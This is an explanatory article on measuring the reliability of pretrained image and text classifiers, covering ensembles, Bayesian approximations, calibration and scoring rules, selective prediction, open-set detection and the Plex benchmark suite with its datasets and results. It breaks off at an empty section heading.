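# Testing the reliability of pretrained models across many uncertainty tasks

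## What must a reliable model do, and how is it measured?

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a probability for each label in a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. Researchers usually judge classifiers by accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is right, using test inputs from the same source as the training data. This doesn't show how well the model handles inputs that differ from the training data, as new inputs often do, or which predictions a user should doubt. If a classifier is right 95% of the time but equally confident in every prediction, its confidence can't help a doctor find the 5% that are wrong.

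A *reliability suite* is a set of tests that scores the same model on several uncertainty and robustness tasks over many datasets. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Google and the University of Oxford, defines reliability as the ability to work consistently across real-world settings. It divides reliability into three areas: a model should represent its own uncertainty, generalise robustly to new conditions and adapt efficiently to new data. The study also calls for one model to do all of this without special tuning for each task, because earlier methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs often improved that skill but worsened others.

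### Pretrained models, ensembles and Bayesian methods

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. *Pretraining* is a first round of training on a very large, general dataset. Tran and colleagues pretrained vision models on up to 4 billion web images and started their language models from T5, a network already trained on hundreds of gigabytes of English web text. Researchers expect that whatever helps a network on such broad data (for example, sensitivity to edges, textures or word order) will also help on narrower tasks with far fewer examples.

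*Fine-tuning* continues training on one task's dataset, starting from the pretrained weights. Since the new task has its own labels, engineers replace the network's last layer with one that has random starting weights. The new dataset can be small. Tran and colleagues use datasets ranging from 1,880 images of textures to about 1.2 million images in ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. After fine-tuning, they test the model on held-out data of the same kind and then on data that differ from it.

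A *deep ensemble* consists of several separately trained networks, and its prediction is the average of theirs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe that most later work follows. Take M copies of the same network (five by default), give each one different random starting weights, train each on the whole training set in a different random order, and average the probabilities:

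$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

An older approach, bagging, trains each member of the ensemble on a random resample of the data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and bagging made the results worse in their experiments. Random starting weights create enough variety on their own. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), networks with different starting weights settle into distinct solutions separated by regions of poor fit. The members can then agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones, which makes their average prediction less confident on the unfamiliar inputs.

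An ensemble of five members takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single model. Tran and colleagues' models use BatchEnsemble, a variant that needs less compute. It keeps one shared weight matrix per layer and gives each member two short vectors that rescale it. Gillis and Trappenberg cite recent evidence that the members of a BatchEnsemble behave almost identically, so it may act more like a single network than an ensemble.

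A *Bayesian method* keeps a distribution over weights in place of a single setting. It starts from a prior, p(θ), which states how plausible each setting θ of the weights is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior, p(θ | D). To make a prediction, the method averages over all settings in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

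If the data leave many weight settings plausible, and those settings give different predictions for x, the averaged prediction is uncertain. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, because Bayes' rule requires a sum over every possible weight setting, so practitioners approximate it. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, and the Laplace approximation places a bell curve around one trained solution. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and averages several passes. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples of weights from the posterior itself, which is more faithful but has usually been far slower.

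Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, note that an ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases, even though it resembles a crude Bayesian average over five settings. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also saw a difference in purpose. Bayesian averaging is meant to find the true model, on the assumption that it is among the candidates, whereas an ensemble combines imperfect models and can do better when none of them is true. Ensembles have mostly outperformed Bayesian methods in benchmarks. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this to the common Bayesian approximations, which gather around one solution and miss the others. Sommer and Rügamer think sampling can improve the Bayesian results, since drawing samples now takes about as long as the initial training. However, their cases typically involve millions of weights, and the largest pretrained models have many times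 more.

### Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge

Ensembles and Bayesian methods both produce several predictions for one input, and the way those predictions differ helps to show where the uncertainty comes from. It can be *aleatoric*, from noise in the data, or *epistemic*, from the model's lack of knowledge. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each from the moderation of online comments. Raters may disagree about whether a comment is toxic because they understand the comment or the guidelines differently, and more training data will not resolve the disagreement. A classifier may also meet a new word or a misspelling that its training data lacked, in which case more data would help.

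The usual way to separate the two uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability, and 1 bit when two labels have half each. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, write the split as

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big(p(y \mid x, \theta)\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

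where 𝔼 is an average over settings of the weights or, in practice, over the members of an ensemble. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies. The epistemic part is the remainder, which equals the mutual information between the label and the weights: how much one would learn about the label by learning the right weights.

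Suppose an ensemble of two members predicts one of two labels. If both members give each label a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one member gives the first label a probability of 100% and the other gives the second label 100%, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. The averaged prediction is 50/50 in both cases, so a user who saw only the average could not tell them apart.

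Band and colleagues use total uncertainty to decide which retina scans should go to a doctor, because noise and ignorance can both lead to a wrong diagnosis. The epistemic part is the more natural choice for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because variation that counts as noise for one model may count as ignorance for another with different features. The split can also understate disagreement between members that are unsure. If one member gives 70/30 and the other 30/70, they favour opposite labels, yet only 0.12 of the 1 bit of total uncertainty counts as epistemic.

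### Three kinds of shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Tran and colleagues illustrate the main kinds with pictures of dogs. For example, a classifier might be trained to name breeds from ordinary photographs.

- Covariate shift: somebody shows it a drawing of a beagle. The inputs look different, but the relation between input and label is the same, and "beagle" is still the right answer. In symbols, p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not.
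- Subpopulation shift: somebody tests it on terriers alone. Photographs of terriers were part of the training data, so nothing here is new, but a good average over all breeds may have hidden poor results on this one group.
- Semantic shift: somebody shows it a coyote. The true class is missing from the list of labels, and every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

The model should still predict correctly on the drawing and the terriers, and its confidence should drop wherever its accuracy does. It cannot predict the coyote correctly, so it can only signal that something is wrong. Tran and colleagues use the term *open-set recognition* only for the coyote task. Many other papers call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, although "out-of-distribution" now also covers drawings and terriers.

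### Calibration and scoring rules

We can compare the measures using two imaginary models that each make ten predictions and get eight right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every prediction. Model B assigns 0.99 to its eight right answers and 0.9 to its two wrong ones.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. The standard measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts n predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

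$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\big|$$

All of model A's predictions fall into one bin with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8, so its ECE is 0, a perfect score. Model B, with separate bins for its two values, has a gap of 0.01 on eight inputs and a gap of 0.9 on two. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.188. (Put both values into one bin and the figure falls to 0.172; this dependence on the bins is one of several known weaknesses of ECE.)

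Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that always predicts the commonest label, and states that label's frequency as its confidence, has excellent calibration and tells the user nothing about any particular input. *Proper scoring rules* guard against this by grading the whole forecast at once. A rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use two of them. *Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The *Brier score* is a squared error over all K labels,

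$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(t_k - p_k\big)^2$$

where t is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest, averaged over the test inputs. Some papers leave out the factor 1/K. For both scores, lower is better, and suites apply them to shifted data as well as to familiar data.

If there are only two possible labels, model B has the better NLL (0.469, against 0.500 for model A), but A has a very slightly better Brier score (0.160, against 0.162 for B). The models have equal accuracy and both rules are proper, but they rank the models in opposite orders because they score near-certainty and confident error differently.

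### Ranking, abstaining and asking a human

Much practical use of confidence depends only on its order. *Calibration AUROC*, which Tran and colleagues take from Kivlichan and colleagues, treats the model's own mistakes as the thing to detect and its uncertainty as the detector. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Here the positive cases are wrong predictions:

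$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}})$$

Model A gives everything the same score, so every comparison is a tie and it gets 0.5, the value for guessing. Model B is less confident on both of its errors than on any of its right answers, and it gets 1. It would still get 1 if its confidences were 0.6 and 0.5, since the measure ignores the numbers and keeps the order. (Error is not the only possible target: a test can also rank inputs by regret, the loss beyond that of the best possible prediction.)

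*Selective prediction* uses the ranking to let a model abstain on the inputs it is least sure of. The tester rejects the most uncertain fraction τ of the inputs, computes accuracy on the remaining 1 − τ, and repeats this for every τ from 0 to nearly 1. Plotting accuracy against τ gives the *accuracy-rejection curve*. The area under this curve is a common summary, but it depends on both the quality of the ranking and the model's accuracy before any rejection. Weather, translation and driving tests use related curves, the error-retention and F1-retention curves.

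Model A gains nothing from abstention because it is as likely to reject right answers as wrong ones. Its accuracy stays at 0.8 on average, and so does its area. Model B removes both of its errors by rejecting 20% of the inputs, and its area is about 0.98.

In many settings a rejected input goes to a person. *Oracle-collaborative accuracy* is the accuracy of the model and the person together when the person can review only a fraction α of the inputs. Kivlichan and colleagues assume that the reviewer is an oracle who is always right, a simplification that flatters every model, and they show that the measure splits neatly:

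$$\text{OC-Acc}(\alpha) = \text{Acc} + \alpha \times \text{RE}(\alpha)$$

RE, the review efficiency, is the share of reviewed inputs that the model would have got wrong. With a budget of 20%, model B sends the reviewer exactly its two errors, and the pair reaches an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. Model A picks inputs at random, so one in five of its picks is an error and the pair reaches 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, the same as if the reviewer had no guidance. A less accurate model can also achieve higher accuracy when paired with a reviewer. At a budget of 10%, a model with accuracy 0.90 and review efficiency 0.3 reaches 0.93 with the reviewer, while one with accuracy 0.88 and review efficiency 0.6 reaches 0.94.

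ECE measures whether a user can take a stated probability at face value, for instance when weighing the cost of a treatment against its likely benefit. Calibration AUROC, the rejection curve and oracle-collaborative accuracy depend on whether the errors are concentrated among the most uncertain predictions. Model A does well on ECE but badly on these other measures, and B does the reverse. B's fault is arguably easier to repair, since a correction learned from further labelled data could lower its 0.9 without changing the order of its predictions. No such correction can fix A's ranking, because A assigns the same probability to all its answers, right or wrong. Kivlichan and colleagues encountered this problem in their moderation experiments, where the Brier score did not track the combined performance of model and moderator. One reason they give is that the score measures ranking only indirectly.

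### New classes, divided labels and few examples

Open-set recognition also uses AUROC, but here the positive cases are inputs from new classes. The last step of a classifier, the softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1 over the known labels. A coyote therefore gets a distribution over dog breeds, with no entry for "none of these". The simplest detector takes the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), which is the ordinary confidence, and uses

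$$U(x) = 1 - \max_k p(y = k \mid x)$$

as the score for unfamiliarity. Suppose two dogs get confidences of 0.95 and 0.6 and two coyotes get 0.7 and 0.4. Of the four dog-coyote pairs, three are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. The mistake comes from a hard photograph of a known breed, which drew less confidence than one of the coyotes. The score cannot tell a difficult dog from an animal that is no dog at all. Tran and colleagues use no examples of the new classes in fine-tuning, so the detector has to work on kinds of input that it has never met.

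*Label uncertainty* is disagreement among human labellers about an input. For such inputs a single correct answer is the wrong yardstick, and a good model's probabilities should match the spread of human opinion. CIFAR-10H, a relabelled set of small web images, has more than 50 human labels per image on average, enough to estimate that spread. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the model's:

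$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{human}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}) = \sum_k p_{\text{human}}(k)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{human}}(k)}{p_{\text{model}}(k)}$$

The divergence, averaged over a dataset, is 0 only if the model matches the human distribution on every image. If people split 60/40 between two labels and the model gives 95/5, the divergence is 0.56 (with natural logarithms), mainly because the model gave only 5% to a label that 40% of people chose. An accuracy test would still count the model as right, because it chose the majority's label.

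To measure *few-shot uncertainty*, Tran and colleagues train on 1, 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class, then compute ECE, calibration AUROC and open-set AUROC with the same formulas as before. A related task, active learning, uses the model's uncertainty to choose which examples people should label next. Its results are plotted as accuracy against the number of labels acquired.

The choice of task can change which uncertainty method looks worth its extra computation. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package and benchmark, compared many methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a widely used image network. A single network was highly competitive when judged by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. Deep ensembles clearly beat it at detecting images from very different collections, of textures and of wild plants and animals. Inputs were ranked by total uncertainty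 in the rejection test but by epistemic uncertainty in the detection test, so the task alone may not explain the gap. Still, the rejection test by itself would have given little reason to use an ensemble.

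## How is a suite of many uncertainty tasks built?

Researchers used to develop uncertainty methods one task at a time. Much of the work measured accuracy and calibration error on ImageNet and corrupted copies of it, while a separate literature dealt only with detecting unknown classes. Tran and colleagues complain that this fragmented the field and that nobody knew whether a gain on one task would carry over to other tasks and datasets.

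Even comparisons within one task could mislead. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews from several areas of machine learning that often found a simpler method worked best. The original experiments had missed this because they were flawed or had tuned the simpler method too little. Research teams also used their own code and experimental protocols, so a gap between two published numbers could reflect differences in data preparation as easily as differences in the methods.

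### Shared code for fairer comparisons

Uncertainty Baselines is a software library from Google and several universities. Each benchmark combines a base model, a training dataset and a set of metrics. For example, one pairs ResNet-50 with ImageNet, and another pairs BERT, an early pretrained language model, with toxic comments from Wikipedia. The metrics include accuracy, calibration error, selective prediction and prediction time, on both familiar and shifted data. In 2021 the library held 83 *baselines*, each a complete, tuned implementation of a method on a benchmark. They covered 19 methods and 9 tasks, with at least five metrics per task.

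Few research groups have the resources to tune that many methods. For the retina-scan benchmark, Nado and colleagues ran 50 trials with different settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout, then another 50 in a narrower range around the best ones. They retrained the best configuration on the combined training and validation data. According to Google Research's October 2021 announcement, *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, the aim was to let others reuse this work and to keep small pipeline differences from affecting comparisons.

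The library made comparisons within a task fairer, but it could not show how most methods perform across tasks. The 2021 paper lists 12 methods for ImageNet, 4 for retina scans and 3 for chatbot requests, and only Monte Carlo dropout and the deep ensemble appear in all three lists. The paper also gives no combined score. Nado and colleagues left the legend off their ImageNet chart so that readers would not use it to rank methods, and pointed readers to online leaderboards instead.

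### Plex: one output for ten types of task

The 2022 Plex study went further by testing the same models on many tasks. *Plex*, short for "pretrained large model extensions", is strictly the name of the models, ViT-Plex for images and T5-Plex for text. The suite that tests them has no name. Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022) announced in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems* that the code would be part of Uncertainty Baselines.

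The pipeline has three steps: pretraining, fine-tuning, and evaluation on familiar and shifted test data. For ImageNet, for instance, the team fine-tunes on 98% of the 1.2 million training images and keeps 2% for validation. They then test the model on the 50,000 standard test images, on seven shifted datasets, on scenes from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and on images with several human labels each.

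All these scores come from the same output, the list of probabilities p(y | x). The calibration and unknown-class tests use the largest probability, and the label-uncertainty test uses the whole list.

This is what Tran and colleagues mean by evaluating a model without customising it for individual tasks. They still fine-tune a separate model for each dataset, and some tasks need their own procedure. In few-shot learning, the standard protocol freezes the pretrained network and fits a simple linear classifier to its features. In active learning, they fine-tune again after each batch of new labels. For the retina scans, they chose between fine-tuned models by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve on familiar data, so selective prediction influenced the tuning.

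The ten types of task fall into the three areas of reliability:

| Area | Type of task | Image datasets | Text datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration | 14 | 10 |
| Uncertainty | Selective prediction | 4 | 10 |
| Uncertainty | Open-set recognition | 5 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Uncertainty | Label uncertainty | 2 | none |
| Robust generalisation | Familiar test data | 5 | 3 |
| Robust generalisation | Covariate shift | 10 | 2 |
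| Robust generalisation | Subpopulation shift | 2 | 3 |
| Adaptation | Active learning | 4 | none |
| Adaptation | Few-shot learning | 9 | none |
| Adaptation | Few-shot uncertainty | 9 | none |

A "pair" is a dataset of known classes and a dataset of unknown classes. The language models have no adaptation tasks because, according to Tran and colleagues, nobody had yet studied adaptation for T5.

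### Forty datasets

The suite uses 14 datasets for fine-tuning and 26 for evaluation under shift. (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 seem to count on both sides, since each also supplies unknown classes for the other.) Seven of the 14 have shifted counterparts:

| Fine-tuned on | Covariate shift | Unknown classes | Label uncertainty | Subpopulation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small web images) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-10H | SP-CIFAR-10 |
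| CIFAR-100 (the same, with 100 classes) | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10, SVHN | none | SP-CIFAR-100 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, YTBB-Robust, ObjectNet | Places365 | ImageNet ReaL-H | none |
| RETINA (retina scans) | Country Shift | Severity Shift | none | none |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | MNLI-mismatched | none | none | HANS |
| WikipediaTalk (online comments) | CivilComments | none | none | CivilCommentsIdentity |
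| NaLUE (chatbot requests) | none | Standard-OOS, Near-OOS | none | NaLUE-tail |

Some of the covariate shifts are artificial. The datasets ending in "-C" add corruptions such as noise and blur to ordinary test images. Other datasets use new images. ImageNet-R has artistic renditions of the known classes, ImageNet-A has unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected in the same way as the original. The two "Robust" datasets contain neighbouring video frames, to test whether a prediction holds when the picture changes slightly. In the retina benchmark, the shift is from patients in the United States to patients in India.

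Some unknown classes are harder to spot than others. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, whereas CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small pictures but of different objects. For subpopulation shift, the "SP" datasets divide the test images into groups of similar meaning, so researchers can see how the model does on the groups where it performs worse.

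The other seven datasets are small, with 1,880 to 8,144 training images each. They cover textures, land seen from above, everyday objects, pets, birds, cars and tissue from bowel cancer. Together with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they make up the nine few-shot datasets.

Tran and colleagues built two datasets themselves, NaLUE and ImageNet ReaL-H. ImageNet ReaL-H uses human ratings from an earlier project that relabelled ImageNet's test images. That project did not send an image to human raters if a group of models all agreed with its original label. For these images, Tran and colleagues give the original label a probability of 100%, which assumes that every rater would have chosen it.

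CIFAR-10 is the only dataset in the suite with a test in every column of the table, so most comparisons between kinds of shift also involve different datasets. This can make it hard to tell whether the shift or the dataset caused a difference in scores. CIFAR-10 is also one of the easiest datasets in the suite, since the study's models already exceed 99% accuracy on its ordinary test images.

### The models and their pretraining

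ViT-Plex and T5-Plex are both Transformers, networks that treat an input as a sequence of pieces. ViT-Plex cuts an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and T5-Plex splits text into words and parts of words. Both come in three sizes:

| Model | Small | Base | Large | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Plex | 22 million weights | 87 million | 325 million | ImageNet-21K, or JFT with up to 4 billion images |
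| T5-Plex | 77 million weights | 250 million | 880 million | C4, a collection of English web text |

ImageNet-21K is a larger, public version of ImageNet. JFT is Google's internal collection of web images. The team released only the models trained on public data, so outsiders can rerun the tests, but not on the vision models with the most pretraining.

Plex adds two things to an ordinary Transformer. One is BatchEnsemble, the cheaper kind of ensemble. The weight matrix of member i is

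$$W_i = W_0 \circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

where W₀ is the shared matrix, r and s are the member's own two vectors, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The product of r and s is a *rank-one* matrix: its entry in row a and column b is just the a-th number in r times the b-th number in s. A member therefore cannot change the entries of the shared matrix independently.

In the large vision model, a typical weight matrix has 1,024 × 4,096 entries, or about 4.2 million. Each extra member of an ordinary deep ensemble adds another 4.2 million weights for that matrix, whereas each extra member of a BatchEnsemble adds 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,120, about 0.1% as many. Plex also uses BatchEnsemble only in the network's last two blocks of layers (the large models have 24), and the members share all earlier layers.

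The vision models use BatchEnsemble in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The language model, T5-Plex, uses it only in fine-tuning because computing power was limited.

### Two replacements for the last layer

The other addition is a new last layer. An ordinary last layer turns the features h(x) computed by the rest of the network into one score per label for the softmax. Both of Plex's replacements give each label a distribution of possible scores, and a wide distribution makes the final prediction less confident. For example, if the first of two labels leads by 2 points, the softmax gives it a probability of 0.88. If the lead is instead equally likely to be 5 points or −1, the average lead is still 2, but the average probability falls to 0.63.

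T5-Plex uses a *Gaussian-process* layer, in which the spread grows for inputs unlike the training data. It first passes the features through cosines with random weights A and b, which stay fixed during training:

$$\phi(x) = \cos\big(A\,h(x) + b\big)$$

The score g(x) for a label then has a normal distribution with a learned mean and a variance that depends on the training inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

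$$g(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\phi(x)^{\top}\beta,\; v(x)\big), \qquad v(x) = \phi(x)^{\top}\Big(I + \sum_i \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\phi(x)$$

Here β contains the trained weights for that label, and I is the identity matrix. The sum is larger in directions of the feature space with more training data, and the formula inverts it, so those directions get a smaller variance. Suppose φ has only two entries and equals (1, 0) for all 99 training examples. A new input with φ = (1, 0) gets a variance of 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01, while an input with φ = (0, 1) gets a variance of 1 because no training data lies in that direction.

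This layer comes from SNGP, a method that also constrains the weights in the earlier layers so that inputs with different meanings stay apart in the feature space. Tran and colleagues leave the constraint out because they find that pretraining already keeps such inputs apart.

ViT-Plex uses a *heteroscedastic* layer, which is meant for noisy labels. ("Heteroscedastic" means that the amount of noise varies from input to input.) The network itself outputs both the mean μ(x) and the covariance Σ(x) of the scores, and the prediction is an average over the possible scores u:

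$$u \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)\big), \qquad p(y = k \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\text{softmax}(u/\tau)_k\big]$$

The temperature τ controls how sharp the probabilities are. The covariance Σ lets the scores for different labels vary together, which is useful if labellers often confuse two breeds of dog but never confuse either with a bus. With 1,000 labels, Σ has a million entries, so the layer builds it from a much smaller matrix. The size of this matrix and the temperature need tuning.

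The Gaussian-process layer deals with epistemic uncertainty and the heteroscedastic layer with aleatoric uncertainty. In ViT-Plex, BatchEnsemble is meant to handle epistemic uncertainty. Tran and colleagues support these choices by ranking the alternatives on the suite's own metrics, where the two combinations ranked best on average for images and text respectively. They used the same suite to justify the design and to evaluate it, which may favour Plex somewhat over methods that other teams developed.

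### From 193 metrics to a reliability score

The evaluation produces 139 metrics for vision and 54 for language. To summarise them, Tran and colleagues convert each metric to a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is better, and take the plain average for each kind of model:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m$$

where M is 139 or 54. Accuracy and the various AUROCs only need to be written as percentages. Calibration error counts against a model, so it enters as 100 − ECE. Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score need rescaling between a best and a worst value. The study takes 0 as the best log-likelihood loss and the loss of a uniform guess over all K labels, ln K, as the worst, which amounts to

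$$s = 100 \times \Big(1 - \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln K}\Big)$$

Consider an ImageNet model with an accuracy of 85%, an ECE of 2%, a calibration AUROC of 0.88 and an NLL of 0.7. The first three become 85, 98 and 88. Since ln 1,000 is about 6.91, the NLL becomes 89.9, and the average of the four is 90.2. On a dataset with 10 labels, an NLL of 0.7 would become only 69.6, because a uniform guess does much better there. (The loss of a uniform guess is not a true maximum: a model that is often confidently wrong can do worse, and the formula then gives a negative value.)

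Tran and colleagues also average the metrics within each area, which gives three partial scores for vision and two for language. The overall scores tend to be close together. In one appendix, for example, four different vision models, from a single plain network to an ensemble of four larger ones, score between 85.99 and 88.66. Because the average is unweighted, a dataset that contributes more metrics counts for more.

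### What later suites cover

None of the four later suites below covers all of Plex's types of task.

| Suite | Calibration | Selective prediction | Unknown classes | Covariate shift | Label uncertainty | Active learning | Few-shot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plex (2022) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Self-supervised benchmark (2022) | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
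| OpenOOD v1.5 (2023) | no | no | yes | within the unknown-class test | no | no | no |
| Torch-Uncertainty (2025) | yes | yes | yes | yes | data only | no | no |
| probly (2026) | metrics only | yes | yes | demonstration only | yes | yes | no |

The narrowest of these benchmarks, *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning* (Bui and Maifeld-Carucci, 2022), measured only accuracy, NLL and ECE, but it still shows how a study on a single dataset can reach the wrong general conclusion. It tested whether networks become more reliable if they also learn to solve puzzles that need no human labels, such as putting the shuffled pieces of an image back in order. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, learning this jigsaw puzzle raised accuracy from 66.2% to 71.0% and lowered ECE from 0.286 to 0.241. On corrupted handwritten digits, however, it lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 71.4% and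 raised ECE from 0.176 to 0.204.

OpenOOD tests one task, detecting images of unknown classes, in great depth, and reports results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) separates "near" unknown classes, which are hard to detect, from "far" ones, which are easier. Its "full-spectrum" test adds shifted images of known classes, such as a blurry photo of a dog. The detector should accept these, so one that flags everything unusual does badly.

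Many detectors have settings that need tuning on examples of unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore provide separate validation images whose classes do not overlap with those in the test. They found that the unknown classes in the first version of OpenOOD overlapped between the training and test data, which turned the detection of unknown classes into ordinary classification.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to Plex's combination of calibration, abstention, unknown classes and shifted data, and it adds tasks such as labelling every pixel of a street scene. It leaves out Gaussian processes because they are difficult to scale to larger models. The software can save a different version of a network for each validation metric, since the point in training that is best for accuracy may not be best for calibration. Using separate versions conflicts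 somewhat with Plex's aim of using one model for everything, but the software can also save the version that does best on a combination of metrics.

Hofman and colleagues' probly can evaluate kinds of prediction that Plex does not, including *credal sets*, which give a range of possible probability distributions instead of a single one. On images labelled by many people, they check how often the set contains the actual distribution of labels. Smaller sets are more informative but contain it less often. They cover changes in the data over time only in a demonstration, and they include no few-shot tasks.

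According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the Uncertainty Baselines repository was last updated on 29 April 2025 and had 122 open issues. The update suggests some maintenance, but it may not have added any methods or tasks. Lafage and colleagues described Torch-Uncertainty as still under development in November 2025 and invited others to contribute. The most recent suite is probly, from November 2026. OpenOOD has a public leaderboard, and newer software reuses parts of its test procedure. Torch-Uncertainty uses OpenOOD's data splits, and Hofman and colleagues follow its evaluation of unknown classes. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci published their code and trained models to accompany a single study.

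## Can models handle unknown classes, ambiguous labels and few examples?

Most comparisons of image classifiers use clear pictures of known classes and models trained on plenty of labelled examples. Each of Plex's less common tasks removes one of these advantages. The 2022 results were strongest on unknown classes, mixed on ambiguous labels and weakest on calibration after training on few examples.

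### Unknown classes

Tran and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the known classes, then mixed known and unknown test images and ranked them by 1 minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The table gives the AUROC for each pair of datasets, with the dataset of known classes listed first. A "plain" model has neither BatchEnsemble nor a new last layer.

| Model and pretraining data | CIFAR-10 / SVHN (far) | CIFAR-100 / SVHN (far) | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (near) | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 (near) | ImageNet / Places365 (near) |
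|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plex Small, JFT | 0.990 | 0.882 | 0.957 | 0.864 | 0.773 |
| Plex Base, JFT | 0.995 | 0.925 | 0.975 | 0.906 | 0.801 |
| Plex Large, JFT | 0.997 | 0.938 | 0.988 | 0.954 | 0.831 |
| Plex Large, ImageNet-21K | 0.996 | 0.932 | 0.983 | 0.934 | 0.842 |
| Plain Large, JFT | 0.996 | 0.932 | 0.986 | 0.929 | 0.828 |
| Plain Large, ImageNet-21K | 0.996 | 0.913 | 0.981 | 0.924 | 0.838 |
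| Deep ensemble, Large, JFT | 0.996 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.946 | 0.834 |

CIFAR-10 against SVHN is too easy to separate the methods, since every large model scores an AUROC of about 0.996. ImageNet against Places365 is much harder. An AUROC of 0.831 on this test means that in about one in six pairs of a known and an unknown image, the model is more confident about the unknown one. Part of the difficulty may be that Places365 consists of scenes, which can easily contain objects that ImageNet has labels for.

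Model size affected the detection of unknown classes more than Plex's additions did. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, going from Plex Small to Plex Large raised the AUROC by 0.090, while going from the plain large model to Plex Large raised it by 0.025. On ImageNet against Places365, the two gains were 0.058 and 0.003. Across models, the AUROC for unknown classes had a 0.99 correlation with performance on the pretraining data. Tran and colleagues suggest that good prediction may matter more for this task than good uncertainty estimates.

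More pretraining data did not always help. When ImageNet supplied the known classes and Places365 the unknown ones, models pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better than the same models pretrained on the much larger JFT, both with and without Plex's additions. ImageNet-21K is closer than JFT to the known classes, and it may also contain some of the supposedly unknown ones.

The choice of score can matter more than the choice of model. Tran and colleagues also tried the *maximum logit*, the largest raw score before the softmax. For the plain JFT model on ImageNet against Places365, this raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.880, a larger gain than any change between models of that size in the table. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so raw scores of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as 3 and 1. If unfamiliar images tend to get low scores for every label, the maximum logit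 keeps that information, which the softmax discards. Using a single output for every task is convenient, but it made detection considerably less accurate on this pair of datasets.

### Distance from the training data

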